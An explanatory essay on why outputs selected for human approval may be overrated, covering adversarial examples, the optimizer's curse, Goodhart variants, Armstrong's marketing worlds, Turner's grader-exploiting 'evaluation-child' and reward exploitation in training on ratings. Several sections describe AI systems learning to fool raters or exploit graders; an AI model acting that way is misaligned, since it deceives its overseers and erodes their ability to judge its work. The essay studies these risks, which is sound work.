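# Judging an output by the selection process that produced it: adversarial inputs to human judgment without a content test

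## What does it mean to suspect an output because of how it was selected?

Suspecting an output because of how it was selected means distrusting it on account of the process that picked it out, whatever it contains. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, take this attitude to outputs that are selected because people approve of them. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a company may have a system draft twenty replies and send the one that scores best, and a political campaign keeps the slogan that tested well. None of these cases requires anyone to lie. The writers worry that a process that selects for approval also selects outputs that people approve of by mistake, and that a reader who checks the selected output by reading it relies on the same judgment that the output has already passed.

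The vocabulary for this worry comes from research on image classifiers.

### How a classifier goes wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda", to an input, such as a photograph. An adversarial input is, roughly, one that leads the classifier into error by exploiting a weakness in how it judges. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the classic account of how this can happen. In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the image, w the weights and η the attacker's change, the total moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker who can shift each pixel by at most ε raises the total most by shifting every pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total then rises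 by εmn. Because n can be very large, the total can change a lot even when each pixel changes only slightly.

In their best-known demonstration, changing each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record made the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Random noise of the same size often has essentially no effect, because the effects of its individual pixel changes cancel out. The adversarial change causes an error because it was chosen using the classifier's weights.

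Nobody disputes that the picture still shows a panda after the change, so everyone can agree that the classifier made a mistake.

### Content, intent or selection

Such an input could be adversarial because of its content, someone's intent to deceive, or the process that selected it. Machine learning researchers have used all three criteria.

A definition by content depends on the input and its neighbours. An image is adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong but gets a slightly different image right. Anyone who has both images and the label can check this without knowing who made the change or why. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from this small-change definition, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes it as often the most intuitive and widely accepted one. The latter also points out that the original image is itself a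 close neighbour of the altered one with a different verdict, and asks why the original shouldn't count as the adversarial one. Many papers mix content with purpose. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) collected definitions from across the literature, some based on small perturbations and others on malicious design.

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples", and by *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) he preferred to reserve it for inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". His example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. He altered no pixels but deliberately looked for a strange setting. A leading model of the time returned only the tag "material", though his family could tell that it was fruit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also hold that an input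 counts as adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and that it need not be special in any way. They describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and crops the video, or films a television screen, to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers can see the alteration and put up with it.

If "adversarial" is defined by the attacker's intent, an input can be adversarial even when the attack fails and the model classifies it correctly. Goodfellow counts this as an advantage, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial inputs would be 100% by definition. Similarly, a reader can have good reason to suspect an output that turns out to be fine.

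*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a test set made by selecting unmodified photographs. The researchers downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users tag what they upload, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They removed every picture that either version classified correctly on any of ten crops, or for which either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then capped each kind of confusion at 15 pictures, so that no one error, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, would dominate. From the remainder, they selected by hand clear pictures that belonged to only one class. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The classifier filter left 8,925 and the cap left 1,452, from which they picked 80, though they could have found hundreds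 more with more time.

The final set contains 7,500 photographs. The team estimated that its own graduate students labelled about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, labelled about 2% correctly, while ordinary classifiers at the time scored 90% or more on ordinary pictures of the same classes.

The people who photographed those dragonflies were presumably not attacking anything. Left among the other 81,000 pictures, any one of the 80 would have been a hard case among mostly easy ones, and the filter turned it into an adversarial input. The filter used only ResNet-50, yet the pictures it kept also fooled other models, including DenseNet, because the models shared weaknesses. By analogy, a second opinion gives little protection if the second judge has the same weaknesses as the first.

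The researchers in this example still wanted failures, but the same filter would have selected the same photographs if someone had run it for an unrelated reason. Selection can also happen without anyone directing it. In the discussion under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a post about designing AI systems that search for highly rated plans, the post's author remarks that the major religions presumably owe their present form to competition among ideas, which requires no deliberate choice. He offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible because the doctrines people still hold are the ones that spread, and each person who passed them on may have been sincere.

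### When the judge is a person

The idea of an adversarial input can apply to people as well as machines. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises deceive human eyes. But applying the definition to people is harder than it looks, because it depends on there being a mistake, and a mistake requires a correct answer.

If a mistake is defined as a departure from human judgment, no input can be adversarial to humans, because human judgment can't depart from itself. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Some questions avoid it because their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a number is prime. The correct class of a picture is less clear-cut, so the researchers assumed that a small alteration leaves the true class unchanged, and used the unaltered picture's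 label as the correct one.

Researchers altered pictures to fool ten image classifiers, showed them to 38 people for roughly 63 milliseconds each, and asked for a choice between two labels, such as cat and dog. When neither label was right, as with a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people chose the label favoured by the alteration more often than expected by chance. When one label was right, people made more errors on the altered pictures than on clean ones. They also made more errors than on pictures with the same alteration flipped upside down, which suggests that the particular pattern caused the errors, not a general loss of image quality.

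The experiment works because people with unlimited time still generally gave the original label, so it in effect compares hurried judgments with unhurried ones. That comparison doesn't help when the unhurried judgments are the ones under suspicion. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that research on fooling people who have unlimited time would need a better source of truth than people's own labels. They also raise the possibility that someone could alter a photograph of a politician to make the face look unusually trustworthy. In that case, the politician's conduct provides a true answer, even though studying the photograph won't reveal it. But for many questions of value or policy, such as whether a tax is fair, people may have no agreed label at all.

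This is why it matters whether an output is adversarial because of its content, the intent behind it, or how it was selected. Hendrycks and colleagues could find their photographs by comparing a classifier's verdicts with the correct labels. A reader who wonders whether an argument about justice has misled her has no such labels. She would have to test the content with the same judgment that may have been fooled, and intent may be absent or well hidden. Sometimes she can only investigate how the argument came to reach her.

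### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, devised a thought experiment that moves in stages from intent to selection. It begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers have confined it to designing possible future worlds and showing each one to human inspectors with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve, the plan goes ahead and works. Armstrong stipulates that the AI performs every step honestly except choosing which worlds to show, which it can do freely.

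The AI then designs what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides something hideous. The inspectors' values, their habits of following up first impressions, and every clever check they can think of make up what he calls the inspection criteria. A whole future is vastly more complicated than any such criteria, so the AI can satisfy them completely and fill the rest of that future with misery.

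People could find a siren world even without an AI to design it, because it is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it. If they ran an unconstrained search through all possible worlds for the one that best met their criteria, the search would involve no malice, but it would include siren worlds, which score extremely well.

Armstrong raises an objection to his own argument. A siren world has to contain both the horror and the machinery that conceals it, which should make such worlds rarer than real utopias, so a search for the top score might usually find a real utopia. He answers with what he calls a marketing world, in which everything goes into scoring well under inspection. Such a world need not conceal any atrocity, but it is good only where being good raises the score. He imagines two superintelligences competing to impress an outside observer. One looks after happy people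 and leaves them alone, while the other runs convincing puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The one with the puppets has the advantage on whatever scale the observer uses, because people who really are happy aren't constantly trying to show it.

Armstrong describes the result as an epistemic version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once someone makes it a target. It is epistemic because the measure is the inspectors' whole means of finding out whether a world is good, rather than the usual statistic, such as an exam score. Adding a second check doesn't solve the problem, because the search then selects for worlds that pass both. Gilmer and colleagues, approaching the subject from engineering, also class adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law. Armstrong's argument is about extreme search, however, and he thinks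 that picking at random among merely acceptable worlds would probably turn out well. He also says only that a marketing world "may well be" terrible. Concluding that it probably is requires assuming that seeming good and being good compete for the same resources.

### Approval and quality

The evaluator is the person or group whose judgment determines which outputs survive. Approval, written U, is the score the evaluator gives an output. Quality, written V, is how true or good the output is, regardless of how anyone judges it. The selection process is whatever determines which possible output reaches the reader, such as a choice among drafts, training on ratings, or an author's wish to please. In Armstrong's search, U is the score under inspection and V is how good the world would really be. The search maximises U, and V affects the outcome only through its effect on U.

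ImageNet-A is an imperfect model of this because its filter used the correct labels to keep only failures, while a process that selects for approval doesn't use labels. A companion set, ImageNet-O, is a closer model. Hendrycks and colleagues took a large stock of pictures, removed every class that ResNet-50 had learned, and kept pictures that it still assigned with high confidence to one of those classes. They selected on the classifier's score, and all 2,000 pictures in the set are high-scoring mistakes because they had already removed the pictures it could have labeled correctly. Among ordinary pictures of familiar things, the same rule would probably have kept mostly correct answers, since classifiers tend to be right more often when they are confident. How much V is lost by selecting for U therefore depends on the pool of candidates.

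According to the thesis that selection makes an output suspect, a reader should expect an output chosen for its U to have less V than its U suggests, whatever the output contains, because the process would have delivered any content that won approval, deservedly or not. A commenter under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* distinguishes between a planner asking what would happen if it carried out plan X and asking what would happen if it generated its plans by method Y. A planner that asks only the first question will adopt whichever plan best fools its own evaluation, whereas one that asks the second can foresee this problem before looking at any plan. Under this thesis, the selection process is evidence against an output even if most approved outputs are good, and a favourable reading does not cancel that evidence.

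The objection is that people mostly approve of good things. They can often tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and when they can, they prefer the correct one. A process that selects for U then also selects for V, and its winner may be better than anything a process indifferent to approval would have found. Another participant in the discussion observes that charitable funders pick the most impressive proposals from a large pile, some of them written to exploit the funders, yet nobody calls grant-making doomed. Funders try to make their evaluation harder to fool. The post's author replied that funders have to deal with other people's ambitions, while someone designing a system from scratch need not build in a part that works to impress the evaluator. That reply is advice about what to build and doesn't settle what to believe about the winning proposal. If approval usually follows quality,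 then learning that people liked an output best seems to be a reason to trust it, and anyone who defends the thesis has to explain when it becomes a reason for suspicion.

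## Why would choosing what people approve of also choose their mistakes?

People who mostly approve of good things still make errors, and a process that keeps whatever scores highest tends to keep the errors that raised a score. Smith and Winkler (2006) worked this out in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, which estimates what each option is worth and recommends the one with the highest estimate. A decision maker should expect the recommended option to be worth less, on average, than she estimated, even if her estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are neither too high nor too low on average.

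### The optimizer's curse

In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, there are three options, all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a normally distributed random error (mean zero, standard deviation one), then picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85, so on average she expects 0.85 from an option worth zero. With four options the gap is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The gap arises because picking the highest estimate favors options with high errors, even though she did nothing wrong in making any of the estimates.

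Auctions work in a similar way. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes bidders who each make an unbiased guess at the value of an item worth $10. The winner probably guessed too high.

The result doesn't depend on bell curves or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim's notes include a short proof. Let the subscript w mark the winner and b the option that is truly best. Then, with U for approval and V for quality as before,

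U_w − V_w ≥ U_w − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first step holds because no option has higher quality than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher score than the winner. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so U_b − V_b averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The winner's overestimate is always at least as large as U_b − V_b, so its average can't be negative.

The curse weakens when the options are far apart, because the evaluator then usually picks the best one. With three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated how quickly the curse weakens, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case, because of a simulation mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007)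 corrected.

Errors that all the candidates share also do less damage, because an evaluator who is equally generous to every candidate still ranks them correctly. Ranking errors come from being more generous to some than to others.

### An overrated winner can still be the best choice

Choosing carefully gains nothing when all the candidates are equally good, but candidates usually differ in quality. Suppose that U = V + E, where U is the evaluator's rating, V is the candidate's actual quality, and E is the evaluator's error. Suppose also that V and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

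Take a candidate with a score of 3. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so someone who knows only the total has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. Their expected values must be equal and add up to 3, so each is 1.5. The same reasoning applies to any score u:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

Choosing the best of N candidates uses only their scores, so a reader who already knows the winner's score learns nothing more about its quality from knowing that it won. The winner's expected quality is therefore half its expected score.

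U has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 10, 100 or 1,000 standard normal draws averages 1.54, 2.51 or 3.24 respectively, and multiplying that average by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score.

| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected score (U) | Winner's expected quality (V) | Expected quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
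| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The judge overrates the winner, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates, from 1.09 for ten to 2.29 for a thousand. But the winner is still much better than an unselected candidate, whose expected quality is zero. The winner among 100 has only about a 1% chance of being below average in quality. Although this judge's errors vary as much as the quality she is judging, she gets about 71% of the improvement that a perfect judge would.

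In this model, a reader should discount the winner's score but has no reason to choose a different candidate. If she knows how much quality and error vary, she can halve the score and be right on average.

More generally, if quality and error are normally distributed with variances σ_V² and σ_E², the share of an above-average score that she should expect to be quality is σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²). If a less careful evaluator makes errors with a standard deviation of 2, that share drops from a half to a fifth. The best of 100 then scores 5.61 on average, up from 3.55, but its expected quality falls from 1.77 to 1.12.

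Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction. The decision maker combines each estimate with what she believed beforehand, giving less weight to noisier estimates, and then picks the option with the highest adjusted value. When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers her expectations without changing her choice. It can change her choice when some options are harder to judge than others.

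### Selection favours what is hardest to judge

Arbital gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the evaluator estimates their value with a standard error of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and her standard error for those is $100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

The best-looking of the five good options will have an estimate of about $12. To beat it, a bad option has to be overestimated by about $32, which is only a third of a standard deviation. Each bad option has about a 63% chance of falling short, so all five fall short only about 10% of the time, and the top-rated option is a bad one about nine times in ten. The highest estimate among the bad options averages about $96.

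An evaluator who picked at random would get −$5 on average. If she picks the option she rates highest, she gets about −$17, so relying on her judgment makes her result worse here, even though she has no bias for or against any option.

Choosing what people approve of also chooses their mistakes because overestimates and underestimates have unequal effects. An evaluator who underestimates a bad option by $100 still rejects it, as she should, but if she overestimates it by $100, she chooses it. She makes more large errors in both directions when options are hard to judge, but only the overestimates affect what she chooses. When outputs compete for approval, this favors claims that people can't easily check. A rater can look up whether a reply gives the right opening hours for a museum, but her opinion of a plan to reform the museum could be badly wrong.

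In this example, the Bayesian correction works if the evaluator knows how noisy each of her estimates is. Suppose she believes beforehand that options are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. She should then give about 98% of the weight to an estimate with a standard error of $2, but only about 2% to one with a standard error of $100. A $12 estimate with the smaller error stays close to $12, while a $96 estimate with the larger error drops to about −$3, so she picks a good option almost every time.

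In practice she may not know these figures. Arbital warns that searching a very large set of options should be expected to find any flaws in the evaluator's prior beliefs or in her estimates of her own error. If she thinks her estimates for museum reforms are accurate to within $2, the correction will barely change them. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing between charitable projects, argues that Bayesian fixes are often unrealistic when uncertainty is large and poorly understood. The case for discounting still holds, but how large the discount should be remains open.

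Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. If U is a stand-in for V, a powerful search for high U will tend to find places where U is higher than V, even if the two agree nearly everywhere else. The search doesn't need to aim at those places, because unusually high values of U are likely to be there.

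But Arbital also says that nobody had written out convincing conditions for when the curse applies, and credits Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, with a counterexample. If U and V follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, picking the highest U is the best available way to get high V. The table above shows this case. Whether the result still holds under extreme selection depends partly on how often the evaluator makes enormous errors, which the next section covers.

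### Four ways for approval to come apart from quality

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and only one of them requires an opponent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants, building on an earlier classification by Garrabrant.

The table shows regressional Goodhart. A company that sends the best-rated of twenty draft replies selects partly for good replies and partly for replies the rater happened to read in a good mood. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because any inexact measure produces it. It is also mild, since the top-rated reply is still the one most likely to be the best.

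In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its usual relationship with quality no longer holds. Suppose that among ordinary tutors, the more encouraging ones get better reviews and also teach better. The tutor with the best reviews out of a hundred thousand may be one who never tells a student that an answer is wrong. This can happen without any change in how reviewers judge, because the pattern found among ordinary tutors had never been checked among extraordinary ones. Armstrong's marketing worlds have the same problem, because his inspectors learned what a good world looks like from worlds that nobody had searched for.

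Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes in a way that raises the score without improving quality. Audiences may reasonably trust confident speakers if knowledge tends to make people confident. An organiser who picks the most confident of a hundred speakers then gets some knowledge along with the confidence. If she instead hires a voice coach to make all hundred sound confident, approval goes up but their knowledge doesn't change. This can happen even if she and the coach both mean well.

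Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent who has his own goal and knows how the evaluator chooses. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the evaluator selects for a score M = G + X, where G is her goal and X is an error. The agent, whose goal is H, only has to select the options for which H·X is high before the evaluator sees them. (They write both goals as G, with different subscripts.) If H and X can each be positive or negative, their product is high when both are strongly positive or both are strongly negative.

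Suppose a lobbyist supplies a committee with draft policies. He removes the drafts that charm the committee but don't help his client, and the ones that help his client but don't charm the committee. Most of the remaining drafts do both or neither. The committee is free to choose among them, but if it picks one it finds charming, it will usually pick one that helps the client. The lobbyist hasn't written anything false or changed anyone's mind, and a member who reads the chosen draft closely may find nothing wrong with it.

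An evaluator can also create her own opponents by rewarding approval. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A reviewer who would otherwise have been honest may write what is popular if his pay depends on popularity.

### Choosing outputs, training on ratings and aiming at ratings

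In the cases so far, the candidates mostly existed before anyone judged them. A person who generates a hundred essays with a model and keeps the one she judges best doesn't change the model. Only her errors about those hundred essays matter, and the number of essays, N, limits how far wrong she can go.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, a system produces answers, people rate them, and developers adjust the system to make highly rated answers more likely. Arbital argues that the optimizer's curse applies here even though nobody chooses from a list of every possible system, because each small adjustment towards higher ratings also makes any overrated answers more likely.

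The kind of error matters more in training. If a rater liked an answer because she was in a good mood, the system learns little from it, because her mood has no stable connection to the answer and its effect tends to average out over thousands of ratings. If she likes confident answers whether or not they are right, the system can learn to give confident answers. Training therefore tends to remove the random errors in Smith and Winkler's model and keep the systematic ones. Yudkowsky worries that human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If they are, asking the raters again doesn't help. A second rating of the best of 100 in the table would average 1.77, and so expose the first rating of 3.55 as inflated, only if its error were independent of the first.

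*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, discusses how serious this is. One participant describes training on ratings as adverse selection for outputs that look good to the rater but are bad. Raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward those they miss, so an accidental misrepresentation could develop over many rounds into sophisticated deception. He considers having people rate a fixed collection of descriptions instead, so that the system being trained can't influence what they see. Developers would fit a model to those ratings and use it to train the system. But he notices that the system would learn to exploit the model as it would have exploited the people.

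The other participant replies that ratings can be slightly wrong as long as they are roughly right everywhere. The danger is in situations where they differ wildly from what people want. One of his everyday examples of ratings going wrong is his memory of a theme park. Queuing took up 95% of his time there but makes up about 30% of what he remembers. A park that trained its managers on remembered enjoyment might build better rides and neglect the queues.

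The first participant isn't fully persuaded that only wild errors matter. At twenty he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day and drifted towards light, quick books, so his measure went wrong even among ordinary books. He also points out that raters reward some answers for being good, so training on ratings should reinforce a mixture of seeming good and being good. The dialogue includes no measurements of that mixture, but later sections of this report cover experiments on it.

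Training a system on ratings does not necessarily make high ratings its goal. Alignment researcher Alex Turner's 2022 argument concerns agents that do have this goal. He wrote the post on highly rated plans whose comments supplied the previous section's grant-making example. In the design he criticises, an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor's only goal is to propose the plan with the highest score. The grader could be a person, a program or a prediction of what a wise person would say.

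To illustrate the problem, Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She can give him one of two motives. "Value-child" cares about doing those things, while "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first both versions of the son act alike, and his mother would be pleased with either.

As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he builds a better model of his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing it, rates plans a little higher when they involve the teacher. So evaluation-child spends more time near the gym teacher and a little less on his work. Later he studies the model for its own sake and finds that if he writes certain strange marks on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, it returns a score of ten million. Good plans usually get eight or nine, so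 he has every reason to do it. Value-child might be clever enough to find the same trick, but he has no reason to look for it because it wouldn't involve any schoolwork.

Turner accepts that ordinary choices also involve the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks among three research projects may reject the best one because he was grumpy when he considered it, but with so few options he is unlikely to make a disastrous mistake. Turner also doesn't object to rating plans and picking the best. Someone who chooses the most fun-sounding of five things to do with his brother is using his ratings to have fun. Evaluation-child's goal is the high rating itself, and as he becomes more capable he searches more widely and finds larger errors. Turner concludes that making the grader cleverer won't fix the design, because the actor will look for whatever weaknesses remain.

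Turner also objects that the design works against itself, since the actor tries to fool the grader while the grader tries not to be fooled. A commenter defending Turner's post went further, arguing that the agent itself should abandon the design on reflection because it works against the agent's own interests. A critic of the post replied that this assumes the agent can regard its grader as mistaken. If the agent has no standard apart from the grader's score, then a plan that scores ten million is an excellent plan, and the agent has no error to regret. The defender admitted having claimed too much.

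That concession concerns only the agent's interests. The mother, unlike the agent, has a standard apart from the score, and she still gets marks on a blackboard when she wanted homework. Her position is even a little worse if the agent sees nothing wrong with fooling her, because it then has no motive of its own to stop.

The critic's other reply is harder to answer. Suppose an AI really values diamonds and finds a way to make them more cheaply by allowing some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so in looking for savings it may in effect be looking for errors in its own concept of a diamond. If people instilled that concept imperfectly, the AI can do well by its own values and badly by theirs. The defender answered that such an AI would at least try to avoid mistakes about diamonds, whereas evaluation-child looks for his mother's mistakes.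 That difference is real, but it protects people only if they instilled the right value.

It is also unclear which kind of agent training on ratings would produce. The second participant in the dialogue on biased ratings expects a heavily trained system to end up aiming at the rating process itself. The reader who defended Turner's post points to an AI system that researchers trained with human feedback to do a backflip, and thinks it learned to do backflips, not to seek high ratings for them. Both are interpreting what goes on inside such systems. The mother couldn't settle this by watching her son's first weeks at school, because both boys do their homework then.

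## When does selecting for approval select for quality as well?

The best case for trusting whatever people liked most is the one that Arbital credits to Garrabrant, in which approval and quality follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated. Measure approval U and quality V in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected quality of an output with approval u is then

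E[V | U = u] = ρu.

Expected quality keeps rising with u, however many candidates there are. If ρ is 0.9, a judge who picks the highest score gets 90% of the improvement a perfect judge would get from the same candidates. A much worse judge can also do well with enough candidates. If ρ is 0.5, her top-scoring candidate out of a thousand has an expected quality of 1.62, compared with 1.54 for a perfect judge's choice from ten.

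The evaluator's errors needn't be independent of quality for this to hold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write U = V + X, where X is the error, and let V and X be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. If quality varies more than error does, the expected quality of outputs scoring above m approaches

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

as m grows, so it rises without limit. The condition on the variances guarantees that a + c, the covariance of U and V, is positive, which brings the result back to Garrabrant's case.

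Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, in what they call "benign" Goodhart, the correlation between approval and quality weakens among the selected outputs and goes to zero as the cut-off rises. If it is 0.9 overall, it is about 0.54 within the top 1% by score. The outputs that remain have nearly equal scores, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is better, though nearly all of them are very good.

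### One marketing output in ten thousand

A high correlation between approval and quality mostly reflects ordinary outputs, and it can hide what happens among the outputs with the highest approval. Suppose that approval (U) and quality (V) follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, except that one output in 10,000 is a marketing output, optimised to seem good, with U = 6 and V = −5. Marketing outputs are so rare that they lower the overall correlation only from 0.900 to 0.894, which nobody would notice in a few hundred ratings.

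| Candidates (N) | Chance that they include a marketing output | Expected quality of the winner if they don't | Expected quality of the winner overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.26 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.92 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.47 | −1.89 |

At first, more candidates help. Going from 10 to 100 improves the best ordinary output by 0.87, and a set of 100 has only a 1% chance of containing a marketing output. But as candidates are added, the best ordinary output improves more and more slowly, while the chance of a marketing output grows almost in proportion to their number until that chance is large. A marketing output beats practically everything else, and choosing it lowers quality by about eight points. Expected quality peaks at about 2.37 with a few hundred candidates. With about 5,000, the winner is on average no better than an output picked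 at random.

In this example, a reader who sees the winning score can detect the problem, because only about one in a billion ordinary outputs scores 6 or more. If marketing outputs scored around 4 instead, some of the best ordinary outputs would score as high, so the score would be much weaker evidence of a problem.

A commenter on Arbital's entry suggests that the pure bell curve doesn't have this problem because it describes each candidate by only two numbers, which leaves a search nothing to exploit except noise. An image or an essay has thousands of features, and adjusting them all can raise the score in ways that ordinary examples never reveal, as when a classifier labelled an altered image of a panda a gibbon.

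### Light and heavy tails

How quickly large errors become rare partly determines whether very high scores come from quality or from error. The distribution of a variable X is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx)·Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The bell curve is light-tailed, and financial returns are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

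Approval is the sum of quality and error, so very high approval could come from both or almost entirely from error. Which is more likely depends on the quantities being added. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, but if two novelists have sold ten million books between them, one probably sold nearly all of those.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what follows. They considered all outputs with approval of at least t and asked what happens to their average quality as t rises without limit. Suppose that V and X are independent and that quality has a finite average but no upper limit. If the error's tail is light enough, then

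E[V | V + X > t] → ∞.

Selecting hard enough for approval then gives as much quality as anyone wants. (Their condition is that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero, which is slightly stronger than being light-tailed. Normal errors meet it.) If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

In this case, the selected outputs have enormous approval but are, in the limit, no better than outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

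For example, suppose an output needs a score of 10 to be selected. One of average quality (V = 0) needs an error above 10, and one with V = 2 needs an error above 8. If errors follow a standard bell curve, the better output is about 80 million times as likely to be selected. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, the better output is only about twice as likely to be selected, and its advantage shrinks to 6% if the required score is 100. Since outputs with V = 2 are also much rarer than average ones, the selected group has almost the same mix of quality as the original pool.

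These theorems describe the limit as the number of candidates grows, and quality can behave very differently before that limit. The pool with one marketing output in 10,000 technically has a light tail, because nothing unusual happens above a score of 6. With ten billion candidates, the best ordinary output would almost certainly beat 6, and the winner's expected quality would recover to about 5.8, but this doesn't help someone choosing from 10,000.

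The light-tailed guarantee also depends heavily on the evaluator's errors being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who is unbiased at every level of quality and never makes heavy-tailed errors. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. When it is between −1 and 1, her error has a mean of zero and a variance of 4, and otherwise she judges perfectly. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs that she overrated. Kwa and colleagues say expected quality approaches 0 as the score rises, but the limit should be 1, because outputs at the top of the middling range need the smallest error to reach a given score. Either way, expected quality stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

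### Why a penalty for straying may not help

Developers who train chatbots on ratings commonly add a penalty for straying from the original model, in the hope that ratings are reliable for outputs like those the original model would produce. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives output x and π(x) is the trained model's probability, then

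D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Training aims to maximise E[U] − β·D_KL(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if approval is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a model with average approval above M and a divergence from the original model below ε. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the original but occasionally produces an output with extremely high approval.

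If scores again have the 1/x³ tail, the original model scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A model that does so in 1% of its outputs gains at least 10 points of average approval and diverges from the original by about 0.15. A model that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10 points, but its divergence is only about 0.0003. More extreme scores allow the same gain with less divergence because the model needs to produce them less often. If quality is light-tailed, such a small change can't improve average quality by much, so nearly all the extra approval is error.

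This doesn't work with light tails. If scores followed a bell curve, outputs far out in the tail would start out so rare that the further out they were, the more divergence it would take to make them common enough to gain 10 points. A limit on the divergence therefore also limits the gain in approval. Kwa and colleagues show that when error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best model's expected quality goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

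The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad models with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that with an ordinary penalty, approval and divergence are both more likely to grow, which could allow quality to grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the rating, and how severely it does so. Once the exploits bring in very high scores, lowering quality reduces approval only a little, while exploiting less often reduces it a lot. If the system has to reduce divergence, it therefore does so by lowering quality.

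Best-of-N limits how far selection can favor an output, since choosing among N candidates can make any output at most N times as likely as it was. With 100 candidates, a one-in-a-billion output wins at most once in ten million selections. With 10,000 candidates, however, a one-in-10,000 output can become the usual winner, as happened with the marketing outputs.

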